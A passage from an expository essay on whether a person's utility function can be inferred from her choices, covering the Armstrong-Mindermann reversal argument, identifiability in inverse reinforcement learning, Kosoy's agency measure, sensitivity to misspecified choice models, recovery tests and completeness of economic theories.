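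Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the account of Ana that people would find reasonable is much longer than the degenerate ones. They argue for this but don't prove it. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include the size of every such effect. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour differently, and in a study of choices between gambles, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing arguments. So an account of Ana's mistakes contains information about whoever is judging her that is not in her policy.

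If this conjecture is false, the reasonable account is only as simple as the degenerate pairs, so simplicity still doesn't single it out. The reversal doesn't depend on the conjecture.

Several obvious repairs fail. Penalizing computing time does not exclude the pair in which Ana wants nothing, because that pair only has to run her policy once. Limiting only the length of the reward function also allows that pair, and limiting only the length of the choice model allows the pair in which she wants whatever she does. Requiring the two parts to be about equally long excludes all three degenerate pairs, but an investigator can evade the rule by using one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

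Some readers have objected that the argument would also apply to physics. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions, and a similar construction yields degenerate divisions that are just as simple, yet this doesn't seem to cause them trouble. But a physicist with a strange division still makes the right predictions. The blog post *preferences as an instinctive stance* points out that someone who looks for Ana's preferences does so in order to satisfy them. The reversed account would lead a helper to do the opposite of what she wants.

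### Ana in reverse

Definition A gave the phone a utility of 0.92, friends 0.41 and work 0. Reversing the signs gives the phone −0.92, friends −0.41 and work 0. The reversed choice model makes the chance of an option fall exponentially with its utility:

P(x) = exp(−u(x)/σ) / Σ exp(−u(y)/σ)

With σ = 1, the terms for phone, friends and work are 2.5, 1.5 and 1, which add up to 5. The model therefore predicts the phone on 50% of evenings, friends on 30% and work on 20%, the same as Definition A. In the reversed account, Ana most wants to work, least wants to be on her phone, and tends to pick whatever she wants less. Observing ten thousand more evenings would not distinguish the two accounts. Neither would offering her the box that locks her phone away, since in the reversed account she accepts the box because she wants it less than going without it.

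The reversed function ranks the phone last, as definition B does. Someone who regards Ana's phone use as a compulsion already believes that her choices are the reverse of what she wants in that one case. Applying the reversal to everything she does is absurd, since it would mean that she pulls her hand away from a flame because she wants to burn it. People reject this because they assume that others mostly pursue what they want. That assumption is very plausible, but they didn't derive it from choices alone. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this gap between choices and wants to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought".

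### Ambiguities that more choices can remove

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have known from the start that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted in a 2000 paper. Most of the ambiguities studied in the field arise even when the choice model is known and correct, and they are milder than those that arise when it is unknown. A reward function is "partially identifiable" when the data narrow it down to a set of candidates but not to a single one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) examines this case.

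One ambiguity is the free choice of zero and unit, which makes no difference to any ranking.

Another arises because today's choices have consequences tomorrow. Suppose that an evening on the phone leaves Ana tired the next evening, that an evening with friends doesn't, and that she gives tomorrow's rewards half the weight of today's. Here are two reward functions, F and T:

| | Phone, when rested | Friends, when rested | Phone, when tired | Friends, when tired |
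|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| T | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |

Under F, Ana prefers friends by half a point and doesn't mind being tired. Under T, she prefers the phone by half a point, but any evening she spends tired is worth two points less. Choosing the phone makes her tired tomorrow, which counts at half weight, so this subtracts one point from the phone's value and leaves friends ahead by half a point. Both functions therefore favour friends by the same amount, and noisy-rational choice predicts the same odds for both.

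T comes from F by a general recipe known as potential-based shaping:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[h(s′)] − h(s)

Here s is the situation, a is the action, s′ is the situation that follows, E is the average over what might follow, γ is the weight on the next evening, and h is any function of the situation. In the example, h is 2 when Ana is tired and 0 when she is rested. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general result that behaviour in a fixed environment determines the reward only up to a change of this kind.

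A common remedy is to fix the reward of one option in every situation. If the investigator decides that friends are worth 0.5 whether or not Ana is tired, the data yield F. According to *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), such a constraint picks one function from a set that all fit the data. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong constraint still fits the data perfectly but gives wrong predictions when circumstances change. They also point out that the logarithm of the choice probabilities, used as a reward, fits any behaviour perfectly. Definition A uses this reward, shifted so that work has a reward of zero. If Ana's evenings have consequences that she cares about, A counts those consequences as part of her liking for the phone.

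New circumstances can separate F from T. Suppose Ana goes on holiday and can sleep late, so the phone no longer makes her tired. F still scores friends 0.5 above the phone, while T now scores the phone 0.5 above friends. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing someone in two environments determines their reward up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. The result holds only if the choice model is correct in both environments. The reversed version of Ana would change her behaviour on holiday in exactly the same way as the ordinary one.

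Choices also cannot show what a person wants in situations that never occur. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, in a fixed environment, an investigator can change the rewards in such situations freely without affecting behaviour. An investigator can sometimes bring the situation about, but for many outcomes this is impossible or cruel. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), de Font-Reaulx observes that he has never had the chance to show that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, yet anyone can guess it, because a scorpion threatens his health. He proposes inferring such wants from other wants. But a plain utility function does not record the reasons for wants, such as wanting a vaccination to avoid flu, so he recommends richer models that do.

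That inference also depends on what the person believes, as the umbrella case showed. In de Font-Reaulx's example, a shopper called Ben picks up a can of anchovies. Earlier evidence that he hates them makes it more likely that he mistook the can for tuna. Inferring beliefs from choices likewise requires knowing what the person wants. In Rawat and Rust's example, professional tennis players presumably want to win their service games, so economists could use the direction of their serves to infer their beliefs about which serves work.

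### Kosoy's reply

Kosoy also uses description complexity, but under ADAM a utility function scores well only if it is short and no short program would maximize it as well as the person does. The function that rewards Ana only for copying her own policy therefore scores about zero. So does a function that gives everything zero, because a one-line program does as well on it as she does. The reverse of a function that Ana maximizes well scores no better, because she does almost as badly on it as possible and almost any short program would do as well.

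Kosoy's earlier formula, which uses random policies for comparison, quantifies this effect. Choosing in the moment, Ana picked the phone on 50 of 100 evenings. Someone choosing at random among the three options would pick it at least that often in about one of every 2,400 runs of 100 evenings, so "the phone" gets a fit score of about 11 bits. "Anything but the phone" matches the other 50 evenings, but random choices would match about 67, so it gets a score of zero.

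The reply rules out the degenerate and reversed pairs because Kosoy doesn't leave the choice model open. Armstrong and Mindermann score pairs, and a choice model that steers people away from what they want scores no worse than one that steers them towards it. Kosoy scores functions by how well the person pursues them, which assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but almost everybody shares it, and a tester who accepts it can rule out the reversed Ana. The assumption does much less to decide between A and B, since Ana does better than chance at getting the phone when she chooses in the moment and at seeing friends when she plans.

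### The failed uniqueness conjecture

Kosoy conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour determines its utility function. The agent she considered was AIXI, which starts with beliefs that favour simple worlds and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. She expected that if AIXI would follow the same policy under two computable utility functions, the functions are "locally equivalent", meaning that near any possible history one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

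Frank_R, a commenter on Kosoy's post, asked whether squaring a utility function would leave the best policy unchanged. Kosoy replied that it would not, because squaring changes the average utility of gambles. Frank_R also asked about small changes to the utility of situations far from any the agent encounters. If a program that plays Go assigned some bizarre position a utility of −1.01 instead of −1, its winning strategy should stay the same. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture as stated is "obviously false", because lowering the utility of what follows an action the agent never takes does not change its behaviour.

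She suggested several repairs, including a version in which utility depends only on what the agent observes and not on its actions. Another commenter found a counterexample to that one. Suppose that an agent sees a green or a red light at each step, and let k be the number of greens before the first red. Let U₂ be 1 − 2^(−k) and U₃ be 1 − 3^(−k), with both equal to 1 if the greens never end. The agent gives a probability of 3/4 to a world where the left button makes the next light green and the right button makes it red. After n greens, the expected shortfall from 1 is as follows:

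| | Left button | Right button |
|---|---|---|
| Under U₂ | at most 5/8 × 2^(−n) | at least 6/8 × 2^(−n) |
| Under U₃ | at most 4/8 × 3^(−n) | at least 6/8 × 3^(−n) |

Always pressing left is best under both functions. But the shortfall from a perfect run is about 3 times as large under U₂ as under U₃ when k is 3, and about 58 times as large when k is 10. So no single multiple converts one function into the other near the endless run.

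A different choice would distinguish U₂ from U₃. Suppose the agent could choose between a certain run of two greens and then red, and a lottery with an 80% chance of endless green and a 20% chance of red from the start. The lottery is worth 0.8 under both functions. The certain run is worth 0.75 under U₂ and 0.89 under U₃, so the agent takes the lottery under U₂ and the certain run under U₃. The agent never faces this choice when it has only the two buttons.

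The commenter noted that "always press left" is a very short program, so the policy has a low agency score, whereas Kosoy is mainly interested in policies whose score has no limit. The commenter suspected that those policies would have the same problem, but did not find an example. Some version of the conjecture may still be true for perfect agents, but it would not cover an imperfect agent like Ana.

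### People who are learning, inattentive or responding to others

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) extends these problems to someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If we know only that the viewer's average regret shrinks towards zero over time, we can learn which option is best by guessing that it is whatever the viewer chose last. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much the viewer likes each option. If Ana settled on seeing friends every evening, her choices would no longer show whether she prefers the phone to work.

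The result changes if the viewer keeps choosing by the noisy-rational formula while their estimates gradually become accurate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can then recover the rewards from the average frequency of past choices, once the total of the rewards is fixed by convention. This works because the viewer still sometimes chooses less-liked options, and how often they do so reflects the gaps between the rewards. So whether the same kind of data can determine the utilities depends on which choice model the observer assumes.

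Attention causes a similar problem. Ana may stay on her phone because finding out who is free takes effort. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) models agents who weigh the benefit of information against the attention cost of acquiring it. Even when the agents act in two or more environments, the method gives a set of possible utility functions and attention costs rather than one of each. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that when two parties respond to each other, it can be impossible to recover a reward exactly from one fixed pair of policies. It therefore aims for a reward that leads to approximately the same responses, but shows that one fixed pair may not be enough for that either.

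An investigator can also learn the choice model from people whose rewards are already known, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes. This requires knowing those people's rewards by some other means and assuming that Ana makes the same kinds of mistakes as they do.

### Evidence from inside the person

Gambles, changed consequences and new situations can help us tell two accounts of Ana apart if the accounts disagree about some choice she could make. The ordinary and reversed accounts agree about every such choice, so telling them apart requires either an assumption about the choice model or another kind of evidence, such as what Ana says. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), which is about AI systems, leaves out what the systems say about themselves and acknowledges that including it could change the predictions. But speaking is also something Ana does, and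 a reversed account can include the claim that she reports the opposite of what she wants. Her words count against that account only if we assume that she usually means them.

Armstrong and Mindermann instead consider the person's reasoning. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, and he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but each leads her to call when combined with the matching belief about Bob's cards.

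Her decision procedure could settle the matter. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, she is after the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she is after Bob. But this works only if the part labelled "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning. The label is a strong hint in a computer program, but a brain has no labels, so a scan of Ana reaching for her phone would help only if the investigator already had good reason to think that a particular signal represents wanting and not, say, dread.

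## Change the modelling choices and try agents with known goals

An investigator can test a definition without learning anything more about Ana. In a stability test, the investigator changes modelling choices that should not matter and measures how much the inferred ranking changes. In a recovery test, the investigator applies the definition to an artificial agent built with a known goal and known errors, and checks whether the definition recovers that goal.

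### Choices that should not matter

Every definition has parts that could just as reasonably have been set another way. The investigator can find them by checking, for each number, formula and category in the written definition, whether a defender would accept a different one. For definition A, these parts include the noise σ, the exponential formula, the options Ana had each evening, and the rule for sorting an evening into phone, friends or work. They do not include the use of choices made in the moment rather than a day ahead. A's defender holds that choices in the moment show what Ana wants, so replacing them with plans produces a new definition.

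The investigator then needs a distance between utility functions that ignores the choice of zero and unit. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a measure called STARC, which removes the differences that cannot affect any ranking of plans, scales both functions to the same size, and takes half the distance between them. For a single evening without consequences, the first two steps are to subtract the average from the three utilities and rescale them so that their squares add up to one. Functions that rank all plans alike are at distance 0, and exact opposites are at distance 1. Skalse and Abate regard 0.5 as very large, and definitions A and B are 0.91 apart.

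Here are four changes to definition A, with invented details about Ana's evenings:

| Change | Phone | Friends | Work | Distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The noise σ is 2 instead of 1 | 1.83 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana picks at random on 30% of evenings and follows the formula on the rest | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Her friends were free on only 40 of the 100 evenings | 0.92 | 2.35 | 0 | 0.58 |
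| On 20 of the 50 phone evenings she was messaging friends, and these count as "friends" | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.56 |

A shift matters if it is larger than chance would produce, or if it would change what someone helping Ana does. In 100 evenings, the number spent on the phone typically varies by about five. Moving five evenings from phone to friends shifts the result by 0.14, so a shift of 0.03 does not matter. The last two changes shift the result by much more than that and rank friends first.

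They need different remedies. Whether Ana's friends were free is a question of fact that better records would answer. If they were free on 40 evenings and she saw them on 30, her choices suggest a strong preference, which definition A misses because it assumes she always had three options. Rachel Freedman and colleagues (2020), cited by Skalse and Abate, found that errors about the available options can be catastrophic for the inferred reward. But better records would not show whether messaging a friend counts as an evening with friends. If A's defender accepts both answers, A does not determine Ana's ranking.

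The investigator should choose the list of changes before seeing results and then run every combination, since two changes can affect the result together even if neither does alone. Four changes, each made or not made, give sixteen versions of A. A useful report includes the largest distance between any two versions and the number of versions that rank each option first. An average would hide disagreement between versions, because the average of two opposed rankings matches neither.

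### When more data makes the answer worse

Kosoy's formula measures a utility function's fit against random policies, so the result depends on how the investigator draws them.

The shopper always picks one of the four red items in a basket of eight. If every sequence of picks is equally likely for a random policy, each pick adds one bit of fit to "pick red things". That function is 3 bits long, so after n picks it scores n − 3. If a 40-bit program produces the shopper's picks, the function "act exactly like this program" scores 3n − 40, because a random pick matches the program's one time in eight and each pick therefore adds three bits of fit.

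| Picks | "Pick red things" | "Act exactly like this program" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | −28 |
| 18 | 15 | 14 |
| 19 | 16 | 17 |
| 30 | 27 | 50 |

The formula favours copying from the 19th pick onward, and by the 30th it makes copying about eight million times more probable than wanting red things. The exact list of picks never had this advantage because each new pick added three bits to its length, while a program's length stays at 40 bits however many picks the shopper makes.

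A reader commenting on *PreDCA*, a summary of Kosoy's protocol, made the same point about their own brain. Once a person's actions outnumber the bits needed to specify their brain, the formula implies that the person wants to act exactly like that brain. The formula uses the person's response to every possible input, so anyone's actions would far outnumber those bits.

The remedy suggested in the comments is to draw random policies by simplicity, so that short programs come up more often. A policy drawn this way has a roughly 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of being the shopper's program. Copying therefore gains at most about 40 bits of fit, however many picks there are, and its own length cancels that gain.

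Kosoy's later measure g₀ has the same effect without any random policies. It takes the length of the shortest program that serves a goal as well as the shopper does, and subtracts the length of the goal. Copying scores at most 40 − 40 = 0. Suppose the shortest program that always picks red takes 8 bits, 3 for "red" and 5 for "take the first thing that fits". "Pick red things", which takes 3 bits, then scores 8 − 3 = 5, whether the shopper has made 19 picks or 19,000.

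But 5 is also the highest score any goal can reach here, because "take the first thing that fits" works for every goal and adds only 5 bits. If the shopper always starts with a tomato, "red things, tomato first" might also score 5. Then g₀ would not show whether the shopper wants to start with the tomato or does it from habit. A lead of 5 bits could also disappear in another programming language, because program lengths in two languages can differ by as much as the length of a translator between them, which could easily be more than 5 bits. Kosoy has described her earlier formula as a best guess after thinking for a short time, and said that theorems showing it meets intuitive requirements would make her much more confident in it.

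A definition can pass every stability test and still be wrong. The rule "everyone wants to work every evening" gives the same answer when the investigator changes the noise or the language. The reversed account of Ana is as stable as the ordinary one. Definitions A and B could both be stable and still disagree about the phone. Instability still counts against a definition, because it shows that the investigator's arbitrary decisions produced part of the answer.

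### How much a wrong choice model costs

Skalse and Abate proved in earlier work that a wrong noise setting never changes the ranking under noisy-rational choice. Other errors, even tiny ones, can be much more serious.

Suppose an evening on the phone gives Ana 50 points but leaves her tired, which takes away 100 points the next day, while an evening with friends gives 0.5 points and has no after-effects. If she gives tomorrow 0.49 of today's weight, the phone is worth 50 − 49 = 1, so she prefers it. An investigator who assumes a weight of 0.50 calculates that, with these rewards, the phone would be worth 0 and Ana would choose her friends. When she chooses the phone, the investigator rejects her true rewards and infers others, even though the assumed weight was wrong by only 0.01.

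Skalse and Abate prove this for every choice model that discounts the future at a constant rate. If the investigator uses the wrong rate, however close to the right one, the method cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 from the true reward. They prove the same for errors about what an action leads to, such as how likely the phone is to leave Ana tired. They suggest that an investigator could avoid these results by excluding the reward functions that cause them, though the true function might be among those excluded.

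They also show that, in any choice model where behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, people who act almost alike can want nearly opposite things. For example, suppose Ana was close to indifferent and had picked phone, friends and work 34, 33 and 33 times. Definition A would put the phone first. Changing one evening could make the counts 33, 33 and 34, which would put the phone joint last and move the result by 0.87.

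Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They also prove that when actions vary continuously, for any set of observations there is a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, but for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. But to construct this person, they had to place small biases on exactly the actions that the investigator observed. Under a further condition, they prove that the average squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the choice model. The condition is roughly that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. They found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, but many natural biases satisfied it in their experiments. In small grid worlds and a Moon-landing game,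 with simulated biases and with data from real people, small errors in the choice model did not cause large errors in the reward.

Skalse and Abate object that this analysis assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which investigators rarely have, and that it measures error as the plain distance between parameters. Two reward functions with small values can be very close on that measure and still rank everything in opposite orders. These are good objections to the theorem as a general guarantee, but the worst cases they prove may be rare. Few people have rewards that nearly cancel, as the 50 and the 100 do, so an investigator would want to know what happens with typical rewards.

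An investigator can sometimes detect a wrong model from the data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four answers that a language model might give. People prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time, and c to b 64% of the time. These preferences are circular, so no utilities can reproduce them. When a or b is compared with c or d, the average log-odds favour a and b. But a noisy-rational choice model fitted to the same preferences gives c and d the higher average utility. An investigator who computed only the fitted utilities would not notice the conflict.

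### Agents with known goals

A recovery test directly shows the effect of an error because the investigator knows what the agent wants. For example, an investigator could build an agent that wants to spend every evening with friends but takes the phone whenever it is within reach. If the phone is within reach on 50 of 100 evenings, the agent chooses the phone on those 50 and friends on the other 50.

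Definition A gives the phone and friends equal utility, so it fails. Kosoy's earlier formula, with all choices equally likely for a random policy, fails by more. The goal "evenings with friends" matches 50 of the 100 evenings, which is worth about 11 bits. The goal "the phone if it is within reach, otherwise friends" matches all 100, which is worth about 158 bits. The added clause surely takes fewer than the 147 bits that would cancel this difference, so the formula includes the error in the goal. An investigator whose choice model includes the error would disregard the evenings when the phone was within reach and recover the goal from the rest.

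Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, ran this kind of test on eight types of error, including random noise, optimism, short-sightedness and the illusion of control. They generated 20 small random worlds, each with ten situations and two possible actions. The agent's goal was one of 64 reward functions. An inference program used up to 30 steps of behaviour to calculate the probability of each candidate. They scored the program by log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the true goal, so lower scores are better. If the 64 candidates are equally likely at the start, a program that ignores the behaviour scores ln 64, about 4.16.

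When the program wrongly assumed noisy-rational choice, it did far worse than with the correct model, and sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. In one grid world, a short-sighted agent went to a nearby reward because it could not see a more distant one. The program inferred that the nearby reward was at least nearly as good as the distant one.

Assuming the correct type of error with the wrong strength often gave much better results than assuming noisy-rational choice. So did assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness. For example, when an agent planned only a few steps ahead, a program that assumed steep discounting inferred the agent's goals better than one that assumed random noise. This is encouraging for Ana's investigator, who might find that she gives too much weight to the next hour without knowing by how much.

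Chan and colleagues also found that an agent's errors can make its goal easier to infer, if the investigator models them correctly. For all but one of the eight types of error, there was some strength at which the goal was easier to recover than from perfectly rational behaviour, given enough data. The exception distorted the size of gains and losses. In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into another lane, and its preference for speed had one of four weights. A car that planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same way whatever the weight, so the log loss was 1.383, hardly better than guessing among four (ln 4 = 1.386). A car that planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if the weight on speed was high enough. The log loss fell to 0.690, equivalent to giving the true weight a probability of about one half.

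Other researchers have tried to infer the errors along with the goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman's *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016) among the studies showing that this can improve the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues, however, report that Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn general biases from behaviour across similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

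An investigator can also do a recovery test mathematically, by assuming a choice model and proving what a standard method would infer from the resulting choices. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) does this for people whose choices depend on what they expect to happen later, as when someone chooses a car partly by how well it will age. The standard method, like definition A, counts expected future benefits as part of what the person wants for its own sake, so it can mistake a means for an end. An AI that pursues the inferred goals can then serve the person's actual goals very badly.

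Kosoy's formula can fail by returning a simpler goal in place of the real one. A reader of *PreDCA* gave the example of happiness. "Certain chemical states in the brain" is probably shorter to describe than the kind of happiness a wiser person would want, and ordinary human behaviour serves both about equally well, so the formula would return the chemical version. A tester could test for this failure with an agent built to pursue a complex goal, in a world where that goal usually coincides with a simpler one.

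Before running any of these tests, the investigator has to decide what counts as recovery. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare several measures for an agent that is still learning. The weakest requires only that the inferred reward lead to choices that are good by the true one. An investigator can meet that standard without learning how much the agent likes each option, as with the viewer who settles on thrillers, but the stronger measures require this knowledge. Kosoy has suggested a theorem that would amount to a practical test. It would show that if a second agent with better information pursued the inferred function, the first agent would end up with more of what it wants than it could have obtained alone.

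Recovery can fail even if the investigator has the right kind of model. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) simulates agents whose choices depend partly on rewards and partly on a tendency to repeat or avoid recent choices. The noise and the scale of the rewards were known, and the fitting procedure searched 82 learning rates, 101 weights and two signs. It still could not always identify the model that had produced a short sequence of choices. Six times, when rewards had a weight of only 0.1, it selected a model with no rewards. The corresponding error for Ana would be to conclude that she chooses how to spend her evenings entirely out of habit, when habit is only the main influence.

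In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) give their method a harder task. It has to learn both what each value means in a given setting and how much weight each agent gives it. They test it in simulations of firefighters and of drivers choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's. In the firefighter simulation, the main difficulty is learning what the values mean. In the road network, the values are correlated, which makes it harder to tell which one an agent is acting on. Ana's evenings have the same problem if the friends she enjoys seeing are also the ones she feels obliged to see.

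Investigators could run a similar test on a language model. One team would train the model to pursue a goal, and a second team, not knowing the goal, would try to find it. The first team could not be certain that the model had learned the intended goal, so if the second team found a different one, the training might have failed rather than the search.

### From built agents to people

A failed recovery test is stronger evidence than a successful one. If a definition fails to recover the goal that a tester gave to an agent with one simple error, we have little reason to trust it with Ana. Success shows only that the definition works for agents of that kind.

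It is easier to infer the goals of built agents than those of people. The 64 candidate goals in Chan and colleagues' random worlds always included the true one, whereas an investigator who describes Ana's evenings as phone, friends or work may have left out what she cares about, which might be not being alone. Each built agent also had one type of error, which its designers wrote as a formula. Chan and colleagues note that people have a mixture of errors, some not yet discovered. A built agent also has a goal stored separately from its errors because somebody put it there. Ana might not have such a goal, but a method that is accurate on built agents would still return one for her.

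Chan and colleagues considered running the recovery test on people by asking subjects for pairs of behaviour and reward function, then trying to predict one from the other. They decided against it because the experimenters would first have to find out the subjects' reward functions, and the test would not reveal mistakes in the experimenters' assumptions about people's errors.

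## Predict choices the definition has not seen

An investigator can test a definition of Ana's utility function by comparing its predictions with choices it has not used. Comparing the definition's result with her actual goal is not possible, because nobody built Ana and so nobody can look up her goal. The investigator sets some of her evenings aside, fits the definition to the rest, uses the fitted utilities and the choice model to calculate how likely she was to pick each option on the evenings set aside, and scores those probabilities against what she did. In tenfold cross-validation, a common version, the investigator splits the 100 evenings at random into ten groups and predicts each group from the other ninety evenings.

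Evenings set aside at random only test whether the definition predicts Ana's choices in situations like those used to build it. Later evenings also test whether her habits last, and evenings with different options test whether her utilities carry over to new choices.

### Scoring Ana's evenings

The simplest score is the share of correct guesses, but it ignores the probabilities behind those guesses. Definition A gives the phone the highest chance, so its best guess is always the phone, which is right on half of the evenings when she chooses in the moment. A rule that gave the phone 80% and the other options 10% each would get the same score, though it greatly overstates how often she picks the phone.

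Log loss, which Chan and colleagues used to score inferred goals, distinguishes the two. For each choice, it is −ln(p), where p is the probability the definition gave to what Ana did. If new evenings follow the old frequencies, A's expected log loss is 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 1.03, and the overconfident rule's is 1.26. Giving each option a probability of one third scores ln 3, or 1.10. The true probabilities have the lowest log loss on average, so exaggerating them doesn't improve a definition's expected score.

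| Expected log loss | Choices in the moment | Choices a day ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Definition A | 1.03 | 1.27 |
| Definition B | 1.55 | 0.90 |
| Guessing | 1.10 | 1.10 |

B predicts Ana's choices in the moment much worse than guessing would, because it gives the phone a 10% chance and she picks it half the time. A does worse than guessing on choices made a day ahead. The definition that matches the behaviour being tested will score better, so by testing choices made in the moment, in the evening, the investigator has already adopted A's assumption about which choices count.

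Testing on equal numbers of both kinds doesn't avoid this. A then averages 1.15 and B 1.22, so both do worse than guessing. A single function fitted to all 200 evenings would score 1.07, better than guessing, A and B. It would rank friends first and the phone second, but that describes neither how Ana plans nor how she acts. A different mix of the two kinds would also give a different winner.

Twenty new evenings in the moment would nearly always be enough to show A ahead of B. But A's lead over guessing is only 0.07, so A would do worse than guessing in about one in five samples of that size.

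### How well anyone could predict her

A score also needs a ceiling, because Ana doesn't always do the same thing in the same situation. The usual method is to ask a person the same questions again and see how often the answers agree. If Ana's in-the-moment choices on different evenings are independent, two of them match 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). But always guessing the phone is right 50% of the time, so A seems to predict Ana's choices better than her own earlier choices do.

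Retest agreement is a useful benchmark, but a definition can exceed it, because a retest compares two noisy answers, while a prediction compares one noisy answer with a steady guess. The strict limit is the best prediction anyone could make from the same facts. For Ana's choices in the moment, that prediction has a log loss of 1.03. More facts could lower the loss. For example, if she always sees friends on Fridays, a definition that includes the day of the week could do better.

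Economists have turned this into a measure called completeness:

completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the theory) / (error of the naive rule − lowest achievable error)

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, measured how completely two theories predicted 8,906 valuations of 50 lotteries by 179 students. Each valuation was the smallest sure amount the student would take instead of the lottery. A theory's completeness is how far it reduces the error of a naive rule, as a percentage of the reduction achieved by the best available predictor. The naive rule predicted each lottery's average payout, and the best predictor was a table of the average answer to each lottery. The mean squared errors were 103.81 for the naive rule, 99.67 for expected utility, 67.38 for prospect theory, which lets people treat chances as larger or smaller than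 they are, and 65.58 for the table. Expected utility was therefore 11% complete and prospect theory 95%.

This result affects the utility numbers because the method of Ramsey and of von Neumann and Morgenstern measures utility through gambles. With the values the study fitted to these students, a 3/4 chance gets a weight of about 0.47. If the traveller who was indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff weighed chances in the same way, Bangkok's utility would be about 0.47, not 0.75.

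The 95% is a limited guide to one person because the table gives every student the same prediction. Most of the remaining error may come from differences between students, which a definition of one student's utility function ought to capture. Completeness also depends on which questions the experimenter asks. In the same paper, a model of how people play unfamiliar games was 67% or 68% complete on two sets of games, but 97% complete on games where one action did much better than the others against an opponent playing at random.

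### Theories that could fit anything

A theory can also be nearly complete because it is flexible enough to fit almost any behaviour. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure this by inventing data. They generate 100 random sets of lottery valuations that obey basic rules, such as that people prefer more money to less, and fit the theory to each set. For each they divide the theory's error by the naive rule's error, and the average of these ratios is the theory's restrictiveness. A theory that fits any data scores 0, and one that never improves on the naive rule scores 1. These are the results for lotteries over gains:

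| Theory | Completeness on real data | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory, three adjustable numbers | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Prospect theory, only the weighting of chances adjustable | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Expected utility | 0.18 | 0.81 |

The full version of prospect theory was on average 71% complete on the invented data, so its flexibility accounts for much of its 95% on real data. A version with one fewer adjustable number is only slightly less accurate and rules out a good deal more possible behavior.

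As long as Ana always has the same three options, definition A can fit any frequencies. Its restrictiveness is therefore 0, and its perfect completeness on choices in the moment shows only that her frequencies stayed the same. A is easier to refute on evenings when her friends are away, when it predicts that she will pick the phone 71% of the time (50 out of 70) and work the rest. If she mostly worked on those evenings, either A's utilities or its choice model would be wrong.

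Holding out data does not solve the problem, because the investigator still fits a flexible theory's parameters to similar data. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, instead takes each theory's parameter values from the literature before looking at the data. With these values, prospect theory keeps 66% of its fitted completeness, expected utility 85%, and disappointment aversion only 3%. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) had suggested a trade-off between completeness (how well a theory predicts) and restrictiveness (how much it rules out). The trade-off disappears in Einsiedler's comparison, where prospect theory with published values rules out about as much as disappointment aversion and predicts far better.

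Einsiedler also asks theorists to declare in advance which situations a theory covers. If A's defender claims that A covers only choices made in the moment, the 1.27 on day-ahead choices is not a failure, but A then makes no predictions about Ana's plans.

### Heart transplants

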